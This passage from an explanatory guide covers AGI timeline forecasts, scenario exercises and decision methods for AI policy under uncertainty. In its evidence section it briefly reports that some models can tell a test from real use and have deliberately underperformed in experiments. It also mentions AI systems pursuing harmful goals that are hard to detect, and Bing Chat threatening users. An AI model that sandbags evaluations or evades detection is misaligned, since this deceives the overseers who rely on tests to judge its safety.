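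Broad timelines can answer this objection if the weights respond to evidence. Suppose the official starts with a weight of one quarter on the fast group, and the next year's results are ones that the fast group had thought three times as likely as the slow group had. The odds in favour of the fast group go from 1:3 to 1:1, so its weight rises to one half. The combined chance of AGI by 2030 then rises from 19% to 33%. (This leaves out the changes each group would probably make to its own forecast.) The range is still broad, but it has moved a long way for a reason the official can explain.

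The argument for broad timelines is a good reason to avoid false precision, but it doesn't justify treating all dates as equally likely. A useful test is to ask forecasters for the dates by which they think AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and what those dates were a year ago.

### The questions that divide experts

Probabilities say how much experts disagree, but not what they disagree about. Sarma and colleagues trace most of the dispute to three questions.

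**Do current methods suffice?** Those who think so point out that larger training runs have kept producing better models across many orders of magnitude. Others expect a limit. The AI researcher Yann LeCun argues that language models lack an internal model of the world and can't plan, and he proposes systems that learn by observing instead of by predicting text. Even so, he said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer, so the two sides may disagree by only a few years. Sarma and colleagues think the best evidence will come from training runs costing $10 billion or more. The key test is whether the resulting models can handle new kinds of problem, since both sides expect benchmark scores to keep rising. If Todd is right that such runs will begin around 2028, people will have to make many decisions before this evidence is available.

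**How fast does AI spread?** In an experiment at Boston Consulting Group, consultants using GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. Researchers in Denmark found minimal effects on the wider economy up to early 2024. These results could mean that AI matters less than its supporters think, or that firms are still reorganising around it. The speed of AI's spread affects the timing of social change more than the arrival date of AGI.

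**How fast do capabilities grow once AI does AI research?** Experts give at least three answers:

- Growth speeds up but stays visible. Paul Christiano's version is that the world economy will double in four years before it ever doubles in one.
- Years of progress take place within months or weeks, perhaps inside a company before outsiders notice.
- Shortages of hardware, data or ideas persist, and a decade or more passes between automating AI research and superintelligence.

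The share of AI research done by AI is the most direct evidence, but Sarma and colleagues warn that a rising share might be needed just to maintain the present pace. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is evidence against this for now, though it doesn't show whether the acceleration will continue.

Combining answers to these questions gives the main positions in the debate:

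| Position | Current methods | Spread of AI | Growth once AI does AI research | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Enough, with small improvements | Probably fast | Fast | AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | Need some new designs | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | Fundamentally limited | No shared view | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
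| Economic sceptic | May be enough | Slow | May be fast inside companies | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The table omits the possibility that current methods are insufficient for AGI but good enough to discover methods that are sufficient. Some sceptics argue that today's systems can't make the necessary conceptual leaps. Their argument has become harder to accept since AI began proving famous conjectures and choosing experiments more efficiently than human experts. If they are wrong, someone could accept every other criticism of language models and still expect AGI around 2030.

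The dividing questions also help set the weights. In the invented example, the fast group might be people who think current methods are enough, so its weight would be the official's own probability that they are right. The 76% in the AAAI survey is the share of respondents who doubted that scaling would be enough, so the remaining quarter can't simply be used as that probability.

### How real exercises chose their scenarios

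A scenario starts with one set of answers to questions like these and describes the world that follows. Several of the main exercises used morphological analysis, in which the organisers list important but uncertain factors, define a few outcomes for each, and write out every combination. They then remove the combinations that make no sense and develop a handful of the rest.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked this way from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no definition. AI research counts as automated, for instance, if AI agents can speed up the whole process at least threefold. In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation and the government's Privy Council Office held a one-day workshop in March 2025 for security officials, researchers and people from industry. *AI National Security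 Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combines how fast AI improves, whether people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, written for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), varies only the pace of progress but describes the results in much more detail, scoring AI on nine abilities from language to robotics.

| Exercise | Starting point | How the organisers narrowed it | Result |
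|---|---|---|---|
| CFG | Nine yes-or-no factors, so 512 combinations | Staff removed inconsistent, implausible or less relevant cases, and about 20 experts commented | Five scenarios with two endings each |
| Cass-Beggs and da Mota | Three variables, 30 combinations | They favoured extreme cases that governments neglect, and about 30 people took part in the workshop | Five scenarios for 2030, three of them with superintelligence |
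| Hobbs and colleagues | Research literature, past trends and interviews with nine experts | They grouped futures by pace of progress | Four scenarios (progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates) and eight variants |
| Government Office for Science | Six uncertainties, updated from a 2023 set | For the 2023 set, experts voted on a shortlist of 13 | Five scenarios on three paths of capability |

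None of these organisations assigned probabilities to its scenarios, and it would be a mistake to infer any, given how the scenarios were chosen. Cass-Beggs and da Mota looked for neglected extremes when choosing the five Canadian scenarios, so the three that involve superintelligence by 2030 don't amount to a 60% forecast. They included superintelligence under human control, which they consider highly unlikely, because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

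CFG likewise left out futures in which powerful AI is free to download and nobody misuses it on a large scale. It considered them plausible but less relevant to policy. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of risks, but a legislator who read the scenarios as a survey of what could happen would be too pessimistic about open models.

Early assumptions can also remove futures that matter. Cass-Beggs and da Mota skipped the case where AI reaches roughly human level and stays there, since they expect superintelligence to follow almost at once. That excludes the view that shortages will delay superintelligence until a decade after AGI, so a labour ministry would find little in the scenarios about living with AGI for ten years. CFG ruled out scenarios in which the United States and China are in an arms race but AI research isn't automated. But governments can start racing long before AI reaches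 that point because of what they expect it to become.

Scenarios go out of date, sometimes within a year. In the Plateau scenario from CFG's *The future of AI*, progress has flattened by late 2026 and investment in ever-larger models has dried up, which did not happen. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025. In their "Progress Continues" scenario, AI in 2030 can do many professional computer tasks that take a person a month. If progress continues at METR's latest rate, by about the middle of 2027 AI would have an even chance of completing a software task of that length. Other professional work will probably take longer, but a scenario written in 2025 to continue the trend may now describe a slowdown, at least in software.

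The Government Office for Science handled this well when it revised its 2023 scenarios. It renamed "AI Disappoints" as "Slow Burn" because AI no longer seemed likely to disappoint conclusively. Even the lowest capability score in the new set corresponds to systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

### RAND's crisis games

Researchers can run a scenario as a game and record what the players decide. In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, participants play senior American officials advising the President, led by a facilitator playing the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a game called Two Moonshots. In the game, intelligence agencies first warn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and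 asks the government for help.

The participants had the same facts but gave different advice. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI would give whoever built it first a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favoured speeding up American AI or slowing down China's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

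The six runs show that an undefined term can change a recommendation to the President and that the officials in the room may not notice, though there were too few runs to show which advice was best. Participants also had to judge whether the technical claims from China and the company were true, and they wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly.

An organiser can test how much this weakness matters by running the game twice with different lead times, such as six months and three years. If the advice changes completely, the lead time is worth investigating before anyone acts on it.

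### Using scenarios without misusing them

Officials can use scenarios to test a draft policy by asking what would happen to it in each future and finding the assumption that makes it fail. Scenarios don't show how likely that failure is, so officials still need the probability range. With the invented figures above, a briefing could give a combined 19% to 33% chance for all the futures with AGI by 2030, without estimating the chance of each one. The next section covers how to choose between policies that fail in different futures.

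#### The comfortable middle case

Given several scenarios, people tend to plan for the one in the middle. Hobbs and colleagues interviewed experts, who expected AI in 2030 to fall within the two middle scenarios, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues". They all thought a much wider range was plausible, but a busy department could easily remember only the two middle scenarios.

The temptation to use the middle scenario as the baseline is greater in the British set, because the third of its five scenarios, "Augmented Growth", is also the most pleasant. In it, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, but people stay involved, new jobs appear, allies agree on safety standards and the economy booms. A finance ministry that used it as its baseline would be assuming both very capable AI and good luck.

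Sarma and colleagues advise planning for harder and less convenient futures, because the resulting tools often work in easier ones too. This is probably true of skills such as testing AI systems, but it is much less true of restrictions, which may be very burdensome if the danger never appears.

#### Mistaking a vivid story for a likely one

Detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true. In one of CFG's endings, "Decentralised mayhem", a company releases a powerful open model, researchers break its safeguards, criminals use it for a wave of hacking, protests follow, and governments in the United States, Europe and China ban the publication of large models. If each of these five events had a 70% chance once the previous ones had happened, the whole sequence would have a probability of

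0.70⁵ ≈ 0.17

The details still help an official see how one failure could lead to another. They become a problem when a committee spends its time debating whether the story is realistic, or prepares only for that sequence of events. Asking participants to write a different route to the same outcome is an easy way to keep them from fixating on the original.

#### No link to a decision

Many scenario exercises produce an interesting discussion but don't change any plans. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a probability alone doesn't show what difference their actions would make. They recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different investment policy or a diplomatic agreement.

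Britain's Department of Health and Social Care came closer to a real decision. According to the Government Office for Science, it took three of the five national scenarios and asked what each would mean for patients, staff and the care system, and whether Britain would build or buy its AI. It then tested the answers in interviews with clinicians, regulators and others.

The department assumed AI would become very capable, reasoning that its main problem was how to use and govern the technology. This focused the exercise but left out both scenarios in which progress slows. The department could learn where the health service would be unprepared for powerful AI, but not which of its investments would be wasted if AI improved more slowly.

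## Choosing policies that hold up if the timeline is wrong

An official with a probability range and a few scenarios still has to choose a policy, and every policy will suit some futures better than others. Decision analysts have several methods for making this choice, which differ in how much they rely on probabilities and in whether they treat the decision as final or as a first step that can be revised later.

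### Expected cost

In this invented example, a government chooses among three policies. It can wait; it can build capacity by hiring technical staff, testing AI systems and preparing emergency plans; or it can introduce strict licensing for anyone who trains a large model. AGI comes either early, by the end of 2030, or late. Each figure in the table is the harm AI does plus the cost of the policy, in arbitrary units.

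| Policy | Total cost if AGI comes early | Total cost if AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 5 |
| Build capacity | 40 | 8 |
| Strict licensing | 30 | 45 |

The expected cost of a policy is the average of its two costs, weighted by how likely each future is. If p is the chance that AGI comes early, the expected costs are:

- waiting: 100p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 95p
- building capacity: 40p + 8(1 − p) = 8 + 32p
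- strict licensing: 30p + 45(1 − p) = 45 − 15p

Waiting is best if p is below about 5%, licensing is best if p is above about 79%, and building capacity is best in between. Two advisers who put p at 10% and 70% disagree sharply about the timeline, but both should recommend building capacity. The combined range of 19% to 33% from the previous section's example is well inside these limits, so narrowing it wouldn't change the decision.

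This method requires a probability, and under deep uncertainty the parties may not agree on one. It also treats a small chance of disaster as equivalent to a certain, moderate loss when the average losses are equal, though many governments would much rather accept the moderate loss.

### Minimax regret

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, build on a rule from the statistician L. J. Savage that needs no probabilities. For each future, the analyst calculates every policy's regret:

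regret = cost of the policy in that future − lowest cost of any policy in that future

| Policy | Regret if early | Regret if late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Build capacity | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Strict licensing | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Minimax regret means choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is building capacity. That policy is close to the best in both futures, though it isn't the best in either.

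Savage thought of this as a rule of thumb for groups that are vague about probabilities, to be used only when everyone is sure that some policy's largest loss would be acceptably small. Lempert and colleagues warn that the rule can be too sensitive to unlikely disasters. The rule also takes no account of how many people hold a view, and participants can manipulate the result. For example, an adviser who wanted licensing could decide the outcome by adding one far-fetched future in which every other policy ends in catastrophe.

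### Why the estimate of harm can matter more than the date

Suppose new evidence suggests that an early AGI would be much more dangerous. The early cost of waiting rises from 100 to 400, and that of building capacity from 40 to 200. The other four figures stay the same. Building capacity now has an expected cost of 8 + 192p, and licensing becomes cheaper once

8 + 192p > 45 − 15p, or p > 37/207 ≈ 0.18

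The upper limit for building capacity has fallen from 79% to 18%, although the timeline forecasts have not changed. The largest regrets are now 370 for waiting, 170 for building capacity and 40 for licensing, so licensing is also the best choice under minimax regret.

With the original costs, building capacity was the best option across the whole range of 19% to 33%. With the new costs, licensing is best across that range, though only narrowly at the lower end. The recommendation didn't depend on the date in either case, but it reversed when the estimate of harm changed. A briefing that spends ten pages on when AGI will arrive therefore needs more than one sentence on what it would do.

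The cost of 30 for licensing if AGI arrives early also needs scrutiny, because it assumes that licences stop most of the harm. If developers could easily get around the rules and the cost were 150, licensing would have a lower expected cost than building capacity only when the chance of early AGI was above 43%. People who agree about when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be can therefore still disagree about whether a particular law would help.

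### Testing a plan against many futures

Two futures are far too few to test a real policy. In robust decision making, as Lempert and colleagues describe it, analysts list the uncertainties, the available actions, the measures of success and the relationships between them. A computer then tests a proposed plan against hundreds to millions of combinations to find those in which its regret is high. People revise the plan and repeat the search. A robust strategy is one whose regret stays small across a wide range of futures and by several standards of success, so that people with different values can support it.

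RAND tried this on the 2005 plan of a California water agency. The plan failed in about 120 of 200 futures, meaning it cost at least 20% more than the best estimate. It failed when three things happened together: rainfall declined, less rain reached underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. RAND then kept the same first steps but had the agency compare supply with demand every five years and act if the gap grew too large. This change alone cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose a version with more recycling and storage, which failed in 25.

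A second RAND study is closer to AGI policy because it involved rare disasters. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would cover. The guarantee saved money if Congress covered almost any share of those losses.

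So the estimate depended heavily on what politicians would do after an attack. The same could be true of AGI. If a government that waits would respond to the first serious incident with a hurried ban, the estimate for waiting should include the cost of that ban.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends robust decision making for the policies that AI companies use to decide when a model is safe to release. It says these policies control releases well within one company but adapt poorly to wider changes. The method is hard to apply here because nobody has a tested model of how AI causes harm. Without one, a computer could produce thousands of results that all share the same mistake.

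An adviser can still vary the assumptions in a spreadsheet and look for those that reverse the recommendation, as in the small-scale calculations above. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures at first, because analysts can remove an implausible one later but can't learn from one they never considered.

### Planning the steps after the first

Most of the improvement in the water plan came from being ready to change it. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) presents a method for planning such changes and applies it to water management in the Rhine delta. For each action, planners work out the conditions under which it would no longer meet its objectives, called its tipping point. The time when the action reaches that point is its "sell-by date", which differs between scenarios. The planners then draw a map, like a metro map, of the actions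 a government could switch to at each tipping point.

In one illustrative map, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. One replacement lasts only about five years before the government has to switch again. Another works for a century in most scenarios but fails in one, and two more work in all of them, at different costs. The map, whose dates only have to be roughly right, also shows which early choices would close off later ones.

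Suppose a government can test AI companies' models only with their consent. That will no longer be enough if a leading company refuses, or if models become so dangerous that the government can't accept gaps in testing. Officials think they will reach that point in two to six years, and a law requiring tests would take 18 months to pass and put into effect. To be ready for the earliest date, they need to start drafting within six months. They can still stop before the final vote if the danger looks more distant by then.

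Lempert and colleagues note that decision-makers may pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices. An adaptive plan should therefore specify who will make the next decision and what evidence they will need. Lempert and colleagues also note that inflexibility sometimes helps in bargaining. A government negotiating a limit on AI training with a rival may be more convincing if it can't easily back out.

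### When waiting is worth it

Waiting can be sensible if the government will learn something in the meantime. The idea comes from environmental economics, where Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can justify restricting an activity.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument with a tract of land that its owner can preserve or develop. Development is permanent. The owner doesn't yet know which use will be more valuable but will find out in the next period. Someone who develops now can't make use of that information, while someone who preserves the land can still choose either use. The value of keeping the choice open is

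option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

Here P and D are the later benefits of preserving and developing, and E means the average over what might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the answer, and the second is the result of choosing now based on averages. The difference is never negative, and it doesn't depend on the owner being especially cautious. Fisher shows that the same formula describes a firm deciding whether to build a factory it couldn't resell. Both the landowner and the firm have a reason to wait before taking a step they can't reverse, whether that step is destroying something or spending money.

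AGI policy can involve both costs that society can't recover and damage it can't undo. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, examined this problem for pollution. Because the costs of a policy can't be recovered, there is a reason to wait for more information. But pollution can do permanent damage, which is a reason to act before all the information is in. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both kinds of irreversibility, so it can favor acting too early or too late.

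A company can't recall an AI model once people around the world have downloaded it. A government also can't easily bring back a start-up that closed because of a licensing rule, or researchers who moved abroad. Irreversibility is therefore an argument both for early precaution and against early commitment. An official who hears only one of these arguments should ask about the other.

In Pindyck's basic model, uncertainty justifies waiting until the estimated harm is well above the level at which an ordinary analysis would approve the policy. The ordinary threshold is multiplied by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that gets smaller as uncertainty grows. The threshold doubles if γ is 2 and triples if γ is 1.5. But pollution in the model builds up gradually, so a short delay adds little damage. If AI could cause a sudden catastrophe, the same factor would be a poor guide.

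The higher-harm version of the invented example shows what waiting for evidence could be worth. Suppose early AGI has a 25% chance. Licensing now has an expected cost of about 41. If the government could wait, always learn the truth in time, and license only if AGI were coming early, the expected cost would be

0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 5 ≈ 11

That is a large saving, but it assumes perfect warning. If the warning might come too late, the government risks paying 400 instead of 30. Waiting is then better than immediate licensing only if the chance of a timely warning is at least 68%.

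Building capacity while waiting reduces the harm from a late warning. Suppose it adds 8 to the cost of licensing after a warning, and the government's cost is 200 if no warning comes in time. This plan then needs only a 36% chance of a timely warning to beat immediate licensing. These figures assume that licensing works as well after a warning as it would today, which may be optimistic.

As the OECD points out, delay has this kind of value only if there is a chance to gather new information. A ministry that postpones a decision for two years without paying for any tests or studies will probably be no better informed at the end, and it will have less time.

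### Whether underpreparing costs more than overpreparing

Many people argue that governments should plan for early AGI even if it is unlikely, because preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues set out both this argument and the reply to it. The argument is that if AGI comes in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and governments could respond with chaotic regulation. If it comes in 2050, governments that prepared will have hired experts and built testing facilities earlier than necessary, but both will have been useful anyway.

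The reply is that this reasoning can justify almost any amount of precaution, since someone can always defend one more measure by pointing to a possible catastrophe. Some of the costs are also easy to miss:

- Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules, while start-ups may not be able to.
- Barriers to open development can concentrate power in a few leading companies.
- Restrictions can prevent people from using current AI for defence, for example in cybersecurity.
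- Researchers may abandon useful projects, and nobody can count the inventions that never happened.

These costs build up slowly and fall on many people, so they attract less attention than a vivid disaster.

Both sides have a point, because they are mostly talking about different policies. In the original example, building capacity has a regret of only 3 if AGI comes late, while strict licensing has a regret of 40. The argument for preparing early therefore works well for building capacity, but the low cost of testing facilities doesn't justify a licensing law.

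To see whether a costly measure is worth it, ask how much harm it would prevent. If early AGI has a 25% chance and would do 400 units of harm, a measure that prevented a tenth of the harm would be worth

0.25 × 0.10 × 400 = 10 units

It would be a bad buy at 50. If someone raises the harm to 40,000, the measure is worth 1,000 and looks like a bargain. But the calculation still assumes that the measure prevents a tenth of the harm, and a frightening scenario isn't evidence that it does.

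Counting the hidden costs can also change which policy is better. In the higher-harm version, licensing costs 45 if AGI comes late. If lost competition and research doubled that to 90, licensing would be the better choice only if the chance of early AGI were above about 33%, up from 18%. Building capacity would then be better across almost all of the 19% to 33% range. Nobody can measure these losses precisely, but a comparison that leaves them out assumes they are zero.

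### Sorting policies by how much they depend on the date

Sarma and colleagues separate policies that are useful on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. They also time each policy according to the kind of evidence that matters for it. The table applies their approach and adds an example of a policy that depends on deployment.

| Policy | How it depends on the timeline | When to act |
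|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, independent testing, tracking AI progress | Useful on any timeline | Now |
| Support for research and training | Useful on any timeline, according to Sarma and colleagues | Continuously |
| Strict safety requirements in the next few years | Assumes short timelines | Only with evidence for that assumption |
| No preparation for job losses until they appear | Assumes long, gradual change | Only with evidence for that assumption |
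| Security against dangerous capabilities | Matched to capability | Before companies release the systems |
| Rules for AI in hospitals or courts | Matched to deployment | When institutions start to rely on it |
| Extra unemployment benefits and retraining | Matched to economic effect | When jobs or wages change, with the system built beforehand |

The last row is easy to misread because a government can wait for job losses before it pays extra benefits, but it has to set up the system for paying them beforehand. Sarma and colleagues note that retraining programmes, benefits that workers can take from job to job, and room in the budget need years of preparation. They also warn that if AI automated a wide range of work quickly, retraining might not be enough because comparable new jobs might not appear.

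Some policies that seem independent of the timeline depend on it in practice. Many of the preparations that Sarma and colleagues recommend would not be ready under the shortest credible timelines, so they advise starting with those that governments can carry out quickly. Seconding a few engineers to a ministry this year may be worth more than a plan for a large institute.

Their advice to support innovation whatever the timeline is also less neutral than it looks. Training more engineers is useful in almost any future. But if powerful AI could arrive before anyone can control it, subsidising bigger training runs increases that risk. Officials should treat support for AI's uses and for safety research separately from support for building the most capable systems sooner.

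In September 2025, about 80 people from government, industry and research met in the US Capitol to discuss steps that would be useful without a confident timeline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists the policy options that came out of the meeting:

- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, such as automating research
- government capacity to test AI systems independently
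- war games and contingency plans
- trusted ways for AI companies to share information and report incidents
- one body to coordinate the government's response, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- closer cooperation with allies, especially those in the AI supply chain

The participants called such steps "no-regrets" actions, but "low-regret" would be more accurate. Building capacity had a small regret in both futures of the example, and a new coordinating body could duplicate existing work or slow down decisions. The term "low-regret" would also remind officials to check each step for drawbacks.

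Negele and colleagues recommend an even smaller first step for Europe. They want the President of the European Commission to request a report on preparing for AGI, modelled on Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, before anyone settles on concrete measures. It would cover how Europe could benefit from AGI without losing its independence, how its institutions could cope with rapid change, and how it could help keep international relations stable. Requesting a report is cheap and easy to reverse, but the report would take time. The Commission could hire technical staff in the meantime, since it will need them whatever the report recommends.

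### Resilience or early limits

The hardest choice is whether to restrict the development of the most capable AI before it has caused serious harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute paper *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should rely mainly on resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, for example by fixing software flaws faster and detecting disease outbreaks sooner. They also want policymakers to make reducing uncertainty a main goal. They argue that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology.

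A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, compares resilience with nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation relies on a single chokepoint, so one leak or one uncooperative country can defeat it, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. The essay also argues that extraordinary measures restrict people before they have done any harm and bypass the normal process of government.

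The essay acknowledges that resilience has its own weakness, because many more people and organisations have to act. Governments have so far been reluctant to invest in it, and restricting a few AI companies looks easier than improving thousands of hospitals and local authorities. The essay warns that governments that neglect resilience now may have to take more burdensome and less effective measures later.

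The case for early limits starts from a forecast of faster change. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly. If AI improves greatly within a year or two, hospitals and local authorities may not have time to adapt. Resilience also depends on society being able to recover from the first serious failures. That may be impossible if AI systems pursue harmful goals in ways people find hard to detect, interrupt or reverse, which worried participants in the meeting at the Capitol.

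Limits may also be easier to enforce early. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and they depend on chips from very few suppliers. If later methods need less computing power, enforcement will get harder. But early limits require a government to decide which systems to restrict while it still knows little about them. A limit in one country could also let developers elsewhere take the lead unless other governments agree to it.

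In the invented example, much of this dispute is about how much harm an early AGI would do to a society that had built capacity but had not restricted development. Narayanan and Kapoor's position fits a figure like 40, because good defences would absorb most of the damage. The case for early limits fits a figure like 200. With a 25% chance of early AGI, building capacity is the better choice at 40 and licensing is the better choice at 200, so the two sides could agree on the timeline and still recommend opposite policies.

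Governments can learn something about that number without waiting for AGI. They could pay for strong defences in a few hospitals and power companies, then have skilled teams attack them with the best available AI. If the defences held as AI improved, that would support relying on resilience. If they kept failing despite proper funding, that would strengthen the case for limits, at least for cyberattacks. The test would show much less about biological weapons or loss of control.

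A government could also pass a law now that lets it restrict dangerous training runs only once specified evidence appears. That would shorten the delay if limits became necessary and avoid most of the drawbacks of limits if they didn't. Companies might still invest less because the power existed, and a future government might use it for other purposes. Narrow wording and an expiry date would reduce both risks.

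## Deciding how much evidence is enough and when to review

If a law lets a government restrict AI once specified evidence appears, someone still has to decide what that evidence is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, but evidence about their risks takes time to collect and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence.

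### Why the evidence comes late

Part of the delay comes from the tests, because a model's performance before release doesn't reliably predict its behavior in use. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models. Some models can also tell a test from real use, and in experiments some have deliberately underperformed. A reassuring result may therefore mean only that the test failed to reveal a dangerous ability.

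AI companies also know things that officials don't, including what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their models did in internal tests. Even when officials have good evidence, major legislation usually takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

How much evidence is enough depends on how a policy's cost compares with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a reporting rule costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm if a danger is real. The rule is worth adopting if the chance of the danger being real is above 1/20, or 5%. A ban that costs 40 units and would prevent 80 is worth adopting only if that chance is above 50%. An official who requires the same evidence for both will adopt the reporting rule too late or the ban too soon.

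### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, during a debate over a proposed AI safety law in California, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024). They argued that "highly committal" policies should require strong evidence of risk, because major legislation could otherwise do more harm than good. They also wanted more research on marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines.

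Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. They also think the existing evidence is biased, for several reasons:

- Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong.
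- Some harms are hard to measure. Researchers can easily spot a model's openly prejudiced statements, but not the subtler biases in how it describes people.
- A disaster may have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.
- AI companies fund or employ many of the people who study AI. Five of the 17 authors of the 2024 statement had business ties that it didn't list.

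Casper and colleagues compare some calls for more evidence to the delaying tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but we now know that the dangers in those cases were real. An official doesn't yet know whether the dangers of AGI are real, and someone who asks for more evidence may be right that there isn't enough.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested after vetoing the proposed law, takes a broader view of evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) include simulations, historical comparisons and scientific prediction as well as harms that have already happened. They point out that people can predict the enormous damage a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. But physicists understand nuclear weapons far better than anyone understands how AGI might cause harm, so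 predictions about AGI deserve less confidence.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule, while requiring nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. The 2024 statement applied its high standard only to highly committal policies. It also supported more transparency and suggested a register of capable models.

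They still disagree about some details, such as rules that apply only above a certain amount of training computation. The 2024 statement found no solid evidence for the numbers in existing policies. Casper and colleagues think a crude threshold is good enough for a process rule, because at worst a few companies do unnecessary paperwork, a burden they call practically negligible. This is probably true of a registration form, but less so of all 15 policies they propose, which include independent risk assessments. They reply that the leading developers had already promised to do the most burdensome of these.

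Another objection is that information from process rules could lead to tougher laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

### Policies that produce evidence

Both sides support measures that would give officials better evidence. The table lists the main ones.

| Policy | What officials could learn | Main limit |
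|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety plans and test results | What a company has tested for, and what it would do about a bad result | Companies may report selectively unless someone checks |
| Outside testing | Whether the company's own results hold up | Testers need enough time and access, and finding nothing doesn't prove that a model is safe |
| Incident reporting | Which harms happen in practice | The first report comes after the first harm |
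| Whistleblower protection | Problems that a company has kept to itself | An employee has to notice the problem and be willing to speak |

Without such rules, companies have a reason not to look too closely for dangers. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns firms about putting dangers in writing, because an opponent could use the documents in court. They propose requiring developers to document risks and letting courts compare a company's records with those of its competitors, so that poor records would become a liability.

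In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues compared fully required independent risk assessments, and only the EU had enacted a requirement to report incidents. California has since adopted rules on incident reporting and safety plans, but Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to judge the effects of such laws.

These policies are most useful when officials know which decision the evidence will inform. A ministry could receive hundreds of incident reports a year and still not know how many would justify a new rule.

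### If-then commitments

People who disagree about how likely a danger is may still agree on what to do if it appears. In a 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues therefore proposed a blueprint matching possible developments, such as a specific AI capability, with policy responses. AI companies have made similar promises, called if-then commitments. For example, a developer might promise to tighten security and monitor how people use a model if it could meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A complete commitment needs a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, a safeguard the company must then apply, and someone to check that the company applied it.

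Companies and governments can also put the burden of proof on the developer. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explained that some frameworks require safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, while others require evidence of safety before a model is released. The difference matters most when a test is inconclusive, because the company can then go ahead under the first approach but has to wait under the second.

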